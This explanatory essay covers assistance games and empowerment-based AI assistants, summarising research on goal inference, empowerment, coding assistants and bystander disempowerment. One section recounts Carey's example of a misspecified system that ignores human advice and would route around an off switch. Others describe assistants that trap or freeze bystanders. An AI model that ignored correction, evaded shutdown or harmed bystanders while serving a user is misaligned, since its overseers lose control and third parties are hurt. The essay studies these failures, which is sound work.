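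Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot starts out 25 percent confident of this. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape would do the same half the time, so the robot's confidence rises only to 40 percent. It therefore puts the last block on top, which makes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, which also makes the wrong shape.

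The robot can solve this by considering what the person would do to make herself understood. If she wanted the second shape, she could make that fairly clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side means she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when people can send such signals without giving anything up, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible result. Ana might make her goal clear just by marking the room "not available" instead of "available later" on a letting site.

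However, a robot that treats people's actions as signals can also misinterpret actions that weren't meant as signals. If someone wants the second shape but puts a block at the side without thinking, this robot will build the first shape, while the simpler robot would have built the second. The demonstration used simulated players and two shapes, so it doesn't show how often real people would do this.

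If people and assistants have no agreed signals, they may have to develop them over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning rules for both players in a repeated game and guarantees that their average reward approaches at least 63 percent of the best they could get together. Halving the guaranteed limit on their shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if they agree on a code beforehand. Most assistance games that researchers have solved are small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier ones typically had about ten possible reward functions or fewer.

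### What if the right motive isn't on the list?

An assistant can be unsure which explanation is right and still have left out the true one. Suppose Ana likes having the room empty, but her assistant considers only two explanations, that she was waiting for news or that she finds it hard to decide. It then assigns zero probability to the true explanation. When she objects to the lease, it concludes that she is being indecisive and may accept the tenant to spare her the trouble of deciding.

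*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which outcome the risky action would have and can advise the system. One system in ten has a sign error in its model of the reward, so it expects the bad outcome to be worth 54 and takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5 percent of cases, the system has this error and the risky action has the bad outcome. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the system.

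An off switch helps only if the system can't choose to ignore it. If it can, the faulty system will carry on because it predicts a better result from doing so. With a switch that always works, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This approach fails if the system can find a way around the switch.

Carey's example is deliberately simple, but it shows a gap in the argument for assistance games. The proof that deferring can't hurt assumes that the system's probabilities are right, and people most need an off switch when those probabilities are wrong. This is a reason to make an assistant like Ana's get her approval for every long lease, even when it is sure what she wants.

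In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, also argued that developers must give models an incentive to ask for oversight of consequential decisions. She was more worried that training might give a model a goal that ignored people's objections than that the model wouldn't know what those objections were.

### Helping without guessing the goal

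Another approach is to give up on inferring what Ana wants and just help her keep her options open. Empowerment is the influence a person's actions have over future states. In its original form, it is the most information that a person's actions could carry about the state that follows:

Empowerment = max [ H(future state) − H(future state, given the actions) ]

H measures uncertainty, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If Ana's room is free next year, she can let it, turn it into a gym or leave it empty, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it has a tenant she can't remove, she can reach only one state, and her empowerment is 0 bits. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment will therefore turn down the two-year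 lease without asking why she keeps the room.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. With the person trapped in the centre, the results over 100 trials were:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
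| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower than a goal-inference assistant with a short, correct list of possible goals, so the better method depends on how good that list is. Du and colleagues also reported that a simpler measure based on empowerment helped real people land a simulated spacecraft.

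Empowerment is hard to calculate in larger settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a version called effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how the person actually behaves. They tested it with simulated people in *Overcooked*, a two-player cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, while one that moved at random scored 69, one that inferred rewards scored 39, and one that used the earlier empowerment method scored 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their assistant scored 8.4 and the others about 6.

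They also proved that, under certain conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. But the proof assumes that the person is as likely to value one state as another, which isn't true of Ana and her gym. Effective empowerment also behaves oddly when a person's choice is certain. If Ana would certainly leave the room empty, her choice carries no information. Her effective empowerment over the room is then zero whether it is free or rented out, so an assistant using this measure would see no loss in renting it out.

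### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. When the next few lines are easy to predict, writing them gives a programmer little influence over the finished program. The paper's method, Empower, therefore trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Empower needs no ratings from people. For each training example, it takes code somebody has already written and keeps the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability.

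They trained the assistants on attempts at 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others, with another language model playing the programmer. Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over assistants trained on ordinary continuations. They then asked 18 people to try an Empower assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions:

| | Empower | Untrained model |
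|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of these people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using Empower more. This is encouraging evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right places. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from where they stopped and how much came from their being shorter.

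The method also treats a choice as important if it is hard to predict, which works better for code than for leases. Most owners of an empty room might accept a good tenant, so Ana's acceptance could be easy to predict, but she still couldn't undo it.

### Whose options?

More options for one person can mean fewer for another. If Ana's assistant had persuaded her brother to promise their mother a home, Ana would have gained a free room and he would have lost one.

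Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used 400 small grids to measure how often an assistant that maximizes a user's empowerment disempowers a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over future states than with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 56 percent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no need to go there.

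But goal inference did no better, with rates of 49 to 96 percent. The highest rate came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The problem therefore seems to come from serving only one person rather than from empowerment itself. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 grids where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The change also reduced the user's reward.

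### Someone who wants to close the door

Empowerment can also work against the user. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. The same applies to marriages, careers and promises, most of which also limit people's choices.

Suppose Karim owns a meadow and tells his assistant to give it to a conservation trust, on terms that forbid anyone from ever building there. If he means it, the gift is worth 10 to him. There is a one-in-ten chance that he would regret it, at a cost of 20. Asking him whether he is sure costs 0.5, as it does for Ana, and we can assume that both answer correctly. The table shows what each policy is worth to them if nobody else steps in:

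| Policy | Ana was only waiting | Ana likes the room empty | Average for Ana at even odds | Karim means it | Karim would regret it | Average for Karim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Ask once, then do as they say | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Never close an option | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Never closing an option is best for Ana if she likes the room empty, and it would also suit someone who values having choices for their own sake. This policy is useless to Karim if he means what he says, because he wants no one, including himself, to be able to build on the meadow. Asking once works well for both of them, but asking Karim again after a clear answer would only add to the burden on him.

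Developers now give instructions a lot of weight. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the company's formal framework for how its models behave, which centres on a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the framework, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. That favours helping Karim make his gift, but Ana has given no instruction about the lease, so her assistant still has to decide whether to ask.
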